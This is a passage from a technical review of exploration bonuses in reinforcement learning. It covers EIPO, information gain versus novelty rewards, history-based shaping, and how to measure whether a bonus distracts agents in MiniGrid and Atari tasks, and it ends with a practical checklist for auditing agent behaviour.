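Neither a schedule nor a family of policies measures whether the bonus is currently costing the agent any task reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, propose a method that does, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). Let J_task(π) be the discounted task reward that policy π earns on average, and J_comb(π) the same for the combined reward. EIPO's aim is to

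maximise J_comb(π_explore), subject to J_task(π_explore) = max J_task(π)

where the maximum runs over all policies. The explorer may collect bonuses only in ways that cost it no task reward. In DoorKey, it could choose the more unfamiliar of two equally short routes, but it could not stay behind to move the key.

Nobody knows the best achievable task reward in advance, so a second policy, trained for the task alone, stands in for it. The Lagrangian form of the problem replaces the strict constraint with a price α ≥ 0 on falling short:

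min over α, max over π_explore, of [ J_comb(π_explore) + α (J_task(π_explore) − max J_task(π)) ]

Collecting the terms that involve the explorer shows that it trains on

(1 + α) r_task + β r_bonus

This has the same effect on its preferences as a bonus coefficient of β/(1 + α). Chen and colleagues start α at 0.5, which cuts the coefficient to two thirds of β. An α of 9 would cut it to a tenth of β.

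Training alternates between the two policies:

1. The task policy plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the explorer until the quantity in square brackets stops rising.
2. The algorithm updates the price: α ← α − η (J_task(π_explore) − J_task(π_task)), where η is a small step size.
3. The explorer plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the task policy until the quantity in brackets stops falling. Then the cycle starts again.

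α rises when the explorer earns less task reward than the task policy, so the bonus counts for less, and falls when the explorer earns more. If the task policy were perfect, α could never fall, because no explorer could earn more task reward. In practice, it falls when the explorer has found something that the task policy has yet to learn.

As with importance sampling, each policy in EIPO learns from data that the other gathered, and this is reliable only while the two policies behave similarly. EIPO limits the probability ratio in each update, as PPO does, to discourage them from diverging.

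Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO on a small map with a reward at the top and a corridor along the bottom, where dots appeared in new random positions every episode. RND agents pursued the dots and earned less than agents with no bonus. EIPO agents did better than both. Their α fell until they began to find the reward, between 0.5 million and 1 million steps, and then rose.

EIPO was tested on 61 Atari games by measuring how often a run with one method outscores a run with another, counting ties as half. RND beat training on the task reward alone with probability 0.49, about chance, which agrees with the earlier Atari comparison. EIPO beat task-reward training with probability 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67), and it beat a version of RND whose β shrinks steadily with probability 0.59. In a few games, such as Carnival, α fell late in training and the score jumped, which a schedule that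 only shrinks the bonus could not reproduce.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, rescaled task reward | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,884 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 137,036 |

The fourth column matters because EIPO also rescales the task reward to a standard size. In James Bond, rescaling alone recovered everything that RND had lost, so only the improvement beyond that can be attributed to the constraint. In Star Gunner, the gain seems to come from EIPO itself. In Gopher, EIPO lost the large benefit that plain RND had brought. EIPO is a safer choice than RND across many games, but it doesn't keep all of RND's benefit. In the 30 games where RND beat the task reward alone, the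 median score (after subtracting the score of random play) was 1.22 times the task-only level for RND and 1.13 times for EIPO.

The method also depends on the bonus it starts with. When Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM and kept the other settings, the gains were less consistent, and Enduro was again the worst case. They attribute the poor result there to EIPO's inability to switch the bonus off completely. The term β/(1 + α) is indeed above zero for any finite α.

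### Frequent task rewards do not always replace the bonus

All these remedies assume that a bonus becomes unnecessary once the agent is earning task reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) suggests that this depends on what the agent gets task reward for. The researchers trained PPO agents with six kinds of neural network, five of which had some form of memory. Each agent received an E3B bonus, a NovelD bonus or none, with ten runs per combination.

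In one task, MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so it can succeed by remembering where it went wrong. The researchers kept the task fixed and changed only the reward. These are the success rates for RetNet, one of the stronger memory networks:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
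| For reaching the goal only | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Also for each step of progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Also a tiny amount for re-entering known tiles | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Also a small cost for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five memory networks when the reward taught the agent the path directly. But when the reward was about as frequent and was given for walking over ground the agent already knew, the agent needed the bonus as much as ever. A schedule that lowered β as soon as task rewards became frequent would help in the first case and hurt in the second.

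The last row poses a problem for EIPO in particular. Without a bonus, every agent learned to stay on known safe tiles, where it avoided penalties but never succeeded. An agent that explores is penalized for stepping off the path, so until it reaches the goal, it earns less task reward than one that stays put. Under EIPO's update rule, α would then rise and weaken the bonus just when the agent needs it. Nobody has tested this, so it is unclear how much it would matter. A weakened bonus might still be enough, since agents succeeded with NovelD even though its average bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong step.

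The study also found that good exploration can be wasted on an agent that cannot use it. On the version that gave a reward only for reaching the goal, E3B raised the success rate of a GRU, an older type of memory network, only from 0.14 to 0.18, and the success rate of an agent without memory fell from 0.06 to zero. In another task, the environment gave the agent ten symbols to repeat in reverse, and the agent's actions could not change what it saw. Neither bonus made a substantial difference there with any network.

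Malegaonkar and colleagues trained a single policy on the combined reward throughout, so they did not test whether a separate task policy would have avoided the harm E3B caused in the second row. It might have, since the explorers there reached the goal often enough to provide useful data. In the last row, a task policy would have needed data from an explorer with a bonus, because agents without one never reached the goal.

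## The view that exploration should be paid for information, not novelty

Lowering β or training a second policy limits the damage a novelty bonus can do, but both remedies still rely on novelty to lead the agent to useful experience. Some researchers think novelty is the wrong target, even for an agent that measures and maximises it perfectly, because an unfamiliar observation may teach the agent nothing. They would instead reward the agent for the information it gains.

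### One choice at startup decides what the agent can learn

The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues separates novelty from information. The alarm rings at most once, and the agent's first action is a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display.

Each observation is a label from 0 to 3 that stands for a digit (0 or 1) in one of two colours. After the first step, readings alternate between the display and the alarm.

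- If the agent inspects, the digit in the first label tells it whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then shows label 0 forever.
- If the agent plays, the first label is random. From then on the agent picks the display's digit by pressing one of two buttons, and the colour is random.

The alarm readings are the same in both modes: 1 at the moment it rings and 0 otherwise.

Under the count bonus, n sightings of one label pay 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is roughly 2√n. Because of the square root, an agent earns more by spreading its observations over several labels. An inspecting agent sees at most two labels other than 0 in its whole life (the startup answer and the ring), so in H steps it collects at most 2√H + 2. An agent that plays and always presses the second button sees labels 2 and 3 on the display and mostly 0 from the alarm. It collects at least

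2√(2H − 4) − 4

At H = 64 the bounds are 18 for the inspecting agent and about 18.3 for the playing agent, and the gap widens as H grows. Over 640 steps, the inspecting agent gets at most about 51 and the playing agent about 82. Every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 steps or more therefore skips the inspection. The true threshold may be lower than 64, which is just a convenient length at which these rough bounds already put playing ahead.

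The result depends on summing the bonus over a limited run. With no time limit, every policy's total bonus is infinite and its average per step is zero, so the bonus no longer favours either mode.

### Comparing policies by what their histories can reproduce

To show that inspecting is better exploration, Viteri and colleagues use a standard that doesn't presuppose any bonus. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone could use only A's record of actions and observations, plus random numbers, to generate records with the same probabilities as B's. The same procedure has to work in every possible world, because the person isn't told which one the record came from. A may run for longer than B, and the probabilities don't have to match exactly, as long as the match can be made as close as desired.

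An inspecting agent's record passes this test against any playing policy. The procedure chooses buttons as that policy would, samples the display's output from the known probabilities, and copies the alarm readings from the inspecting agent's record.

The reverse fails because the startup answer would have to come from a playing agent's record. After any stretch of silence, that record is the same whether the alarm never rings or rings later. A procedure given the same record in both cases gives each answer with the same probability, so in one case it is wrong at least half the time. If a policy inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2, however long it runs.

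This standard is demanding because it considers only the worst world. Viteri and colleagues also give the worlds prior probabilities: one half for an alarm that never rings, with each extra delay half as likely as the one before. After ten silent alarm readings, the chance that the alarm will still ring is about 1 in 1,000. For many purposes that is enough for the playing agent to settle the question, though it has to wait for the readings. The error of one half remains only because there is always some world where the alarm rings later.

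### Several other rewards also lead to the display

Viteri and colleagues worked out the best policies for a range of intrinsic rewards, using the alarm and a few smaller examples.

| Reward | Example | What the best policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, 64 steps or more | Alarm | Play |
| Surprise, −log of the predicted probability | Alarm | Play |
| Empowerment | Alarm | Play |
| Entropy of the states visited | Three states | Move to a random state that reveals nothing, and stay |
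| Entropy of actions and next states | Five states | Read the unknown bit one time in three |
| Size of the change in beliefs | Alarm | Inspect |
| Size of the change in beliefs | Four bits | Learn three bits and never the fourth |
| Information gain, discounted | Alarm | Inspect |
| Information gain | Four bits | Learn all four |

Surprise fails because the display's colour is a coin toss, so even an agent that predicts perfectly gets a bonus for watching it. Empowerment fails because the agent can always control a digit on a working display, whereas the display is dead when the agent inspects. That control gives the agent a bonus of one bit at every display step, even though it already understands everything about the display.

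The four-bit example concerns rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs. There are 16 equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. One opening action reveals the whole string at once, while another reveals three bits over three steps and never the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities the agent gives to the worlds. The agent earns 15/8 for learning the whole string at once, but it earns 1 for each bit learned singly, so it gets a total of 3 from the option that reveals less.

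Information gain avoids this. It measures the drop in the agent's uncertainty, in bits, and its expected total depends only on how uncertain the agent was at the start and at the end. Learning four bits earns a total reward of 4, and learning three earns 3, whether the agent learns them all at once or over several steps.

Viteri and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another has higher total information gain. A related reward based on the Brier score, which uses squared probabilities, has the same property. The guarantee can fail with infinitely many worlds. In the alarm example, total information gain with no time limit is two bits for every policy, because an agent that watches long enough learns the same amount on average. Discounting restores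 the preference for inspecting because inspecting provides the information sooner.

They also construct a score that goes up with every strict improvement in any set of worlds, by penalising a policy for each experiment its record cannot reproduce. No general algorithm can compute this score. In planning tests on 22 small sets of worlds, a finite version led to smaller reproduction errors than the Brier reward in 18, tied in two and did worse in two. But they designed that comparison after looking at the cases, and in an earlier version of the test the finite version never won.

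Defenders of novelty can reply that these are theorems about perfect optimisation in machines designed as counterexamples. The theorems don't show what PPO will do in DoorKey, and Viteri and colleagues say that learning is a separate matter. The examples refute the claim that maximising novelty always amounts to exploring well, but they don't show how often it fails to.

### The value of knowing and the value of being somewhere

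The record-based standard counts every fact equally, whether or not it helps with a task. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) value information by the reward it lets the agent earn. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats learning as a decision problem. Its state combines the agent's physical situation s with the history h of everything it has experienced. A learning algorithm is then a policy, and the best one earns the most expected reward while it learns, with each possible world weighted by its initial probability.

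Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of being worth 150 per step and is otherwise worth nothing, and each move between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95:

- Eating the weed forever is worth 420.
- Moving to the bush and staying there, whatever it turns out to hold, is worth 280.
- Trying the bush and going back if it is empty is worth 600.

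An algorithm that plans as if its beliefs will never change places no value on information, so it never acts just to gather it. Lidayan and colleagues model many common methods this way, including policy-gradient methods such as PPO. An exploration bonus can make up for the value these methods leave out.

If h₀ is the empty history at the start, the value of any state splits into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

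The bracket is the value of information, which is how much more the agent can expect to earn from s because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is what s was worth before the agent learned anything. (Bad news has a negative value of information under this definition. Finding out at the weed that the bush is empty lowers the caterpillar's prospects from 600 to 420. Averaged over both possibilities, being told the truth is worth about 62.)

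A good bonus tracks either the value of information or the value of opportunity. Counts, prediction error and information gain are meant to signal the value of information, while a reward for keeping a robot close to the ball signals the value of opportunity. In DoorKey, holding the key has a high value of opportunity if the designer knows that keys open doors. Opening the door for the first time also brings information, since it shows the agent what is behind it. Putting the key down in a tenth cell has neither kind of value, but a bonus based on counts of full states still rewards it.

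Lidayan and colleagues use the same distinction to explain when each bonus misleads the agent. A prediction-error bonus works if the world is nearly deterministic and most of what the agent can learn matters for the task. A count-based bonus fails when the agent can watch a television with an endless supply of different but useless channels, even if nothing on it is random.

### Shaping with a potential that never falls

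The split tells a designer what to reward but doesn't stop an agent from chasing the reward afterwards. For that, Lidayan and colleagues extend potential-based shaping from physical states to histories. The added reward is

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

where the potential φ can depend on everything that has happened in training, including earlier episodes.

They prove that if φ has an upper limit and never decreases, the added reward eventually stops mattering. Within an episode, all the potentials cancel except the first and last, so a policy can gain from the shaping only by raising φ before the episode ends. Once φ is within ε of its final level, no policy can gain more than ε this way, so a policy that maximises the combined reward is within ε of the best possible task reward.

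PBIM, by contrast, takes its bonuses back at the end of every episode. Lidayan and colleagues consider this unsuitable for rewarding information, because what the agent has learned is still useful after the episode ends.

In the 12-cell example room, φ could be the number of different states the agent has seen in all of training, which cannot exceed 1,152. Each arrangement of the key would then raise φ only once. But with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and φ at 500, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 501 − 500 = −4.01 for a step to a new state and −5 for a step to an old one. The new state is still better, but both rewards are negative, so an agent could avoid them by ending the episode early. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. When one ends early, the remedy is to add the shaping rewards for all the missing steps to its last step.

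The main test used Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag. Each step costs 1 until it gets there. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with several added rewards, ten runs each:

- A reward for distance from the valley floor taught the agent to stay away from the flag, so that it could keep collecting.
- Ordinary shaping, with the current distance as the potential, kept the right optimum but did not speed up learning.
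- Shaping with a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far brought the agent to the flag sooner, and it went on reaching it.

In a simpler test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, the potential was the number of different levers tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without shaping and still settled on the right one. That potential counts novelty, so the form of the reward protected the agent, not a switch from novelty to information. The theorem therefore supports the policy-invariance view at least as much as this one. It also gives no guarantee about the early stages of training, when an agent shaped by a count of arrangements would still spend time rearranging keys.

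### Information gain runs out by itself

A designer who rewards information directly may not need such a guarantee. Suppose the agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible rules of its world and updates it after every step. The information gain of a step is the amount by which the update reduces the distribution's entropy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that a bonus based on this gain converges to zero as data accumulate, provided that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the true dynamics. The value of each state under the task reward plus the bonus then converges to its value under the task reward alone. The bonus fades more slowly when the dynamics are irregular or involve many variables.

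The agent can only compute the exact gain after it has seen the outcome and updated its beliefs, which is awkward for planning and expensive with large neural networks. A common approximation trains several networks to predict the next state and uses

expected gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If every network predicts a 50–50 coin toss, both terms in the formula are one bit and the expected gain is zero. If half the networks predict heads with certainty and the other half tails, the average prediction is still 50–50, but each network's prediction has zero entropy, so the expected gain is one bit. Like Plan2Explore, the formula rewards only disagreement between the networks.

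The paper tested this on a version of Mountain Car with random disturbances that were stronger at high speed and near the valley floor. As the networks trained, the expected gain fell towards zero, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero. An agent that planned ahead with the networks then had 1,000 steps to find the flag. It succeeded in 18 of 20 runs when it sought expected gain and in 8 of 20 when it sought entropy. Planning also mattered, since PPO agents that received either bonus after acting never reached the flag within 1,000 steps when the disturbances had constant strength.

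How soon information gain would stop rewarding key drops depends on the model. A network can soon learn one rule for all cells, but a table with a separate entry for every state has to learn the result of a drop in each cell separately, so its information gain would behave much like a count-based bonus.

The other practical objection is the amount of computation required. Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives exact uncertainties, need computing time that grows with the cube of the number of observations, and a separate model for every quantity they predict. Ensembles of networks need less computation but give only approximate uncertainties, and planning with them adds further computation. The paper recommends accepting the extra computation where each step in the environment is hard to obtain, and says that simpler bonuses may be enough where data are easy to collect.

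### In open-ended play, information gain did not go with progress

If information is the right target for exploration, we might expect the players who make the most progress in an unfamiliar game to gain the most information. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, tested this in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and fight monsters. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over, who played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. They also trained agents for a million steps, with 13 runs for each type of reward.

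The researchers measured progress mainly by the achievements a player unlocked, such as making a pickaxe, and compared it with three quantities:

- the entropy of the situations the player had been in, which is high for varied play
- information gain, estimated from how often the player had tried each action in each situation
- empowerment, the influence of the player's actions on what happened next

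People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship. The researchers suggest that a player can score highly on information gain by trying every action everywhere, although most actions in most places do nothing. Similarly, NovelD's agents gathered more information than agents rewarded for achievements, but did worse on most measures of progress.

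This finding is awkward for the case against novelty, because entropy and empowerment are among the rewards that fail in Viteri and colleagues' examples. The two findings are compatible, because Crafter's designer counted every meaningful change under the player's control as an achievement. The game's design therefore almost guarantees that variety and control accompany progress, whereas the alarm machine's display offers plenty of both without leading to progress.

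The measurements also have weaknesses. The estimate of information gain is based on counts, so it leaves out what a player learns by working out that a useless action will be useless everywhere. Empowerment was summed over all situations, with untried ones counted as low, so players who had already explored more would tend to score higher. A correlation among 50 people cannot show what would happen to an agent trained on any of these measures.

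*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) trained agents on rewards for information gain and empowerment in a MiniGrid room with deadly lava and with ice on which the agent slid at random. Agents that kept a simple table of the room's dynamics explored for 10,000 steps with no task reward. Those rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but they often died because they kept returning to the ice to learn the odds of where they would slide, and slipped into the lava. Those rewarded for empowerment stayed where they started. Adding the two rewards gave the most discoveries per death, though the advantage was smaller for agents that had to learn to represent the room from images.

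A bonus that is certain to fade can still last too long. An agent can learn a fixed rule in one or two tries but needs many to learn the odds of a random one. Information gain on the ice would eventually have fallen to zero, but these agents kept dying in the meantime.

An information-seeking agent is also rewarded for learning things that are of no use. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell warn that information gain can be a distraction in worlds with many irrelevant dynamics. Like GMC, such a reward could keep an agent busy with a complicated but useless machine in DoorKey's first room. Their own value of information would give no reward for studying the machine, because knowing how it works does not raise the task reward. But computing that value requires knowing how likely each possible task is and planning through everything the agent might learn, which is intractable in all but small problems.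 Practical methods therefore reward the amount of information and leave its relevance to the designer, who decides what the model has to predict.

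## How often irrelevant exploration takes over, and how to tell

Whether any of these remedies is worthwhile depends on how often a bonus pulls an agent away from its task. If distraction is common and severe, a designer has good reason to take on the extra work of a policy-invariant bonus or a model that measures information. Tuning β and accepting a few wasted steps may be enough if distraction is rare, or mild and brief. Few experiments can settle this, because most researchers plot only the task reward over training. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues knew of only a handful of papers that had examined how agents with a bonus behave.

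### What a reward curve leaves out

An agent that solves the 8 × 8 DoorKey task in 20 steps earns a reward of 0.972. If it also drops the key and picks it up again ten times along the way, it needs 40 steps and earns 0.944. That difference is hard to see on a plot running from 0 to 1, and the success rate is still 100%.

A low curve is just as ambiguous. When Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained agents on this task without a bonus, the average return ended at about 0.78. Eight of the ten runs had learned the task and two had failed, so the average doesn't describe any of the agents. Since there was no bonus, distraction by one can't explain the two failures.

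A bonus can also help an agent reach the goal sooner and then make it dawdle, and the learning curve shows only the net effect. Where RND scored below the baseline in the Atari comparison by Taïga and colleagues, we can't tell from the scores whether an agent was busy with something irrelevant or had simply learned badly.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured how closely exploration correlates with task reward in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded 2.1 billion steps of play in three Atari games and Minecraft by up to seven kinds of agent, including one that acted at random and one that did nothing. They then computed how varied each agent's observations were, how much the agent could have learned about the game's rules, and how much influence its actions had. These measures had correlations with task reward of 0.54, 0.49 and 0.41, respectively. Even the highest correlation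 leaves about 70% of the variation in task reward unexplained, though these figures are rough because they come from only 26 pairs of agent and game.

### What the behavioural measures detect

Researchers have used or proposed several measures that look at behaviour more directly.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task return, with the bonus left out of the total | Lost or delayed success | The reason for the loss, and short cycles that cost little |
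| Steps until the first and third success | Whether the bonus speeds up the search | Anything the agent does once it has learned the task |
| Position coverage (share of cells visited) | An agent stuck in one area | Key drops and door toggles, and whether the new cells were any use |
| Heatmap of positions | Where the agent lingers | What it does there, and in what order |
| Policy divergence | A change in where the agent spends its time | Whether the change is for better or worse |
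| Pick-ups, drops and toggles per episode | Repeated handling of objects | Other distractions, such as turning on the spot |
| Share of the bonus earned by each kind of event | Which events the bonus rewards | Whether the agent repeats them for that reason |
| Time spent near a distractor | The pull of a distractor the designer knows about | Distractors nobody has thought of |

An agent trained with a novelty bonus still acts as it learned to when the bonus is left out of the reward total at test time, because an ordinary policy does not take the bonus as an input. To find out whether the bonus is keeping a behavior in place, the designer has to set the bonus weight β to zero and train the agent further.

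An agent can cover much of its environment and still do poorly at its task. Kayal and colleagues tested four intrinsic rewards, including DIAYN, a method that first trains an agent to develop behaviours that are easy to tell apart and only then trains it on the task. During task training, DIAYN agents covered the most positions on three of the four maps, including DoorKey, but DIAYN generally had the lowest return of the four intrinsic rewards.

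The time to first success can also mislead, because agents that find the reward sooner can be slower to learn from it. On DoorKey, agents with a bonus for acting unpredictably reached the goal for the first time before ICM agents did, but took longer to reach it a third time.

The most direct way to check the reward itself is to measure the share of the bonus that each event earns. Blad and colleagues used this method to find that ICM rewarded their agents for turning on the spot. But a large share doesn't prove distraction, because a good bonus in DoorKey should also reward the first time the agent picks up the key and the first time it opens the door.

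### Five maps, three bonuses and ten runs of each

The 2025 study by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues is the fullest attempt to measure changes in behaviour. They chose mostly maps that PPO can learn without a bonus, so that they had normal behaviour to compare with. They used DoorKey in two sizes, an empty 16 × 16 room, FourRooms (four connected rooms with the start and goal in random places) and RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one.

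The researchers trained agents with no bonus and with each of three bonuses: a lifetime count bonus, ICM, and policy entropy, which measures the randomness of the agent's choice of action rather than novelty. They also trained agents with each bonus under GRM, which takes every bonus back later in the episode. This made seven kinds of agent, each trained ten times per map. They tuned β by hand for each map and method.

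| Map | No bonus | Count bonus | ICM | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | Learned in 8 of 10 runs | Learned soonest | Learned second soonest | Learned in 8 of 10 runs |
| Empty 16 × 16 | Learned | Learned slightly sooner | No sooner | Slightly sooner, but less stable |
| FourRooms | Learned | Slightly lower return | Lower return | Lower return |
| RedBlueDoors | Learned in 8 of 10 runs | Learned in all 10 | Learned in all 10 | Settled on a poor policy |
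| DoorKey 16 × 16 | Never learned | Learned in 4 of 10 runs | Never learned | Never learned |

The count bonus did better than no bonus on four maps and slightly worse on one. The FourRooms heatmaps are consistent with distraction. ICM agents spent much of their time in the starting room and the rooms next to it and seldom found the room with the goal, while agents without a bonus had learned to keep moving from room to room.

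GRM had mixed effects. On the small DoorKey map, it delayed learning with the count bonus. On RedBlueDoors, it reduced the count bonus's successful runs from ten to seven, but on the large DoorKey map it raised them from four to six. On FourRooms, the entropy bonus with GRM was the only one of the six with an average return at least as high as that of the agent without a bonus. Tuning may explain part of this, since the count bonus on FourRooms had a β of 1 without GRM and 0.05 with it.

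### How far the agents' paths diverged

To compare behaviour, the researchers let each trained agent act for 5,000 steps on each of ten random layouts and recorded where it stood. They then computed

divergence = (1/N) Σ |S(i, j) − S′(i, j)|

where N is 5,000, S(i, j) is the number of steps that the agent with a bonus spent on tile (i, j), S′(i, j) is the same for the agent without one, and the sum runs over all tiles. The result is 0 if both spent their time in the same places and 2 if they never stood on the same tile. Half the divergence is the share of steps that would have to move to other tiles to make the two records match.

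| Added reward | DoorKey 8 × 8 | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Count bonus with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Entropy bonus with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

On DoorKey, the agents with a count-based bonus spent about 20% of their steps on different tiles from the agents without a bonus. In theory, GRM leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it brought the agents closer to the no-bonus behaviour in only five of the twelve comparisons.

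These figures are hard to interpret because the study does not report how far two agents trained without a bonus would diverge from each other. The 0.99 in the RedBlueDoors column suggests that ordinary variation is large. The bonus coefficient there was 0.000001, and the entropy of a choice among seven actions is at most about 1.95, so even 1,000 steps of completely random behaviour would earn a total bonus of about 0.002, far too little to compete with the reward for a successful episode. Such a small bonus might still steer the agent before it has found any task reward, or these ten runs may have gone badly by chance.

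Divergence also doesn't distinguish a worse policy from a different but equally good one. In the empty room, one agent could follow the top and right walls to the goal and another the left and bottom walls. Their divergence would be close to 2, although one route takes only one more turn than the other.

The heatmaps are also ambiguous evidence. On DoorKey, they show the count and entropy agents visiting the edges of the room, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest may be a sign of reward hacking. But their agents without a bonus sometimes took an edge route to the key too, so the bonus may not be the cause.

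A heatmap also cannot show the behaviour that prompted much of this debate. An agent that opens and closes a door for 50 steps makes the same bright spot as one that stands idle in front of it. The researchers concede that their heatmaps leave out the order of the agent's actions, and mention video analysis as an unexplored alternative.

The final policies of agents with a bonus were sometimes further from the ideal and sometimes closer to it, and the researchers conclude that the side effects may be less undesirable than the literature suggests. That conclusion is fair for agents whose β had been tuned for each map, but it may not hold when β is carried over from a different task.

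The paper is also inconsistent about how long these agents trained, giving 20.48 million frames in one place, 10 million in another and 2 million in a third. Its settings, 1,000 rollouts of 128 frames in 16 parallel copies, multiply to 2.05 million. If that is right, the lifetime-count bonus had much less time to fade than it would have over 20.48 million frames. With visits spread evenly over the 1,152 states of the 12-cell example room, the bonus would end at about 0.024β instead of 0.0075β.

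### Other MiniGrid results point the same way, with one conflict

Kayal and colleagues ran the study that this one was modelled on, with five runs per method and 40 million steps. When agents saw the grid as numbers, the count bonus gave the best return on all four maps, followed by ICM. The entropy agents explored unnecessarily or got stuck in particular areas, most clearly on FourRooms and RedBlueDoors. When agents saw images instead, the entropy bonus did better than counting hashed images, so the ranking depends on how well the method can identify states.

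The two studies conflict on FourRooms. In the earlier one, by Kayal and colleagues, the count bonus gave the best return, and scores were close to 0.9. In the later one, by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, it gave a slightly worse return than no bonus, and scores were nearer 0.6. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suspect that the earlier agents trained on a single layout per run, but Kayal and colleagues describe FourRooms as randomly generated and mention fixed layouts only for their heatmaps. The later study also used a β 200 times as large and probably about a twentieth of the training, either of which could explain the difference. The evidence that a count bonus distracts agents on FourRooms is therefore weak.

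Episodic bonuses with a small coefficient also look fairly harmless in this kind of task. In calibration runs for *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer gave agents an episodic novelty bonus with β = 0.001 on DoorKey and two other tasks. After a million steps, these agents did not differ clearly from agents trained on the task reward alone, though with five runs per group only a large difference would have shown up. In Metoyer's other study, which used twice the training and 20 runs per group, agents with the bonus solved DoorKey in 17 runs and task-only agents in 11.

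### In a noisy room, behaviour changed more than success did

None of those maps contains a deliberate distractor. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one to a maze and timed how long agents stayed near it. The maze has four rooms, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The distractor was an extra number in the agent's observation that appeared only in the bottom-left room and changed at random at every step.

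One study compared PPO plus an RND bonus with a goal-conditioned method that receives no reward. The goal-conditioned agent is shown what the goal looks like and heads for states that resemble it according to its learned features. States it has visited without finding the goal gradually lose that resemblance, so the agent moves on to new ones.

The RND agents spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, and kept doing so after finding the goal. Yet adding the noise lowered their success rate by only about 11%, from 90% in the quiet maze. The goal-conditioned agents' success rate fell by about 8%, from 98%. Judged by success rate alone, the two methods would seem almost equally resistant to noise.

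This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the two methods also differ in many other ways. Better controls would be to run PPO without a bonus in the same maze, and to measure how long RND agents spent in that room before the noise was added.

Bastankhah and colleagues also measured coverage, which was 0.91 for RND and 0.36 for the goal-conditioned method. Higher coverage is worse here because they counted each combination of position and noise value as a separate cell, which raised the total from 121 to 371. An agent could therefore increase its coverage by standing still in the noisy room and waiting for the noise value to change.

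A second test removed the noise and let the agent move freely along a third dimension that was irrelevant to the task. This is closer to moving a key around DoorKey's first room, since the agent itself produces states that are new but useless. RND agents covered about 65% of the 1,331 cells, and the goal-conditioned agents covered about 40%.

### A procedure for checking an agent

A practitioner who suspects that a bonus is distracting an agent could combine these measures as follows.

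1. Train one group of agents with the bonus and another on the task reward alone, using the same layouts and the same amount of training. Add a policy that chooses every action at random. Use about 20 runs per group if possible, because with five or ten, one or two failed runs can reverse a ranking.
2. Count events from changes in the simulator's state, not from the agent's choice of action. Metoyer counts a pick-up only when the agent goes from carrying nothing to carrying something. An agent can choose "pick up" a hundred times while facing an empty tile.
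3. Check the event counter itself. An audit of Metoyer's first counter found that it missed pick-ups and door changes on the last step of every episode, and all door changes during the first training episode of each parallel copy of the environment.
4. Test every agent on the same unseen layouts, with a fixed number of episodes from each parallel copy. Metoyer at first kept whichever episodes finished soonest, which favours quick successes. Correcting this lowered one novelty agent's score on the large DoorKey map from 0.845 to 0.787.
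5. Separate solved from unsolved episodes, and count repeated events per 100 steps as well as per episode.
6. Add up the bonus earned on pick-ups, drops, toggles, turns and moves, and compare each share with the share of steps that the agent spends on that action.
7. Take these measurements throughout training, since a habit can come and go. In KeyCorridor, agents that Metoyer rewarded for relieving simulated needs reached a median peak of up to 28 key pick-ups per episode early on. By the end the median was below two, and every agent had solved the task.
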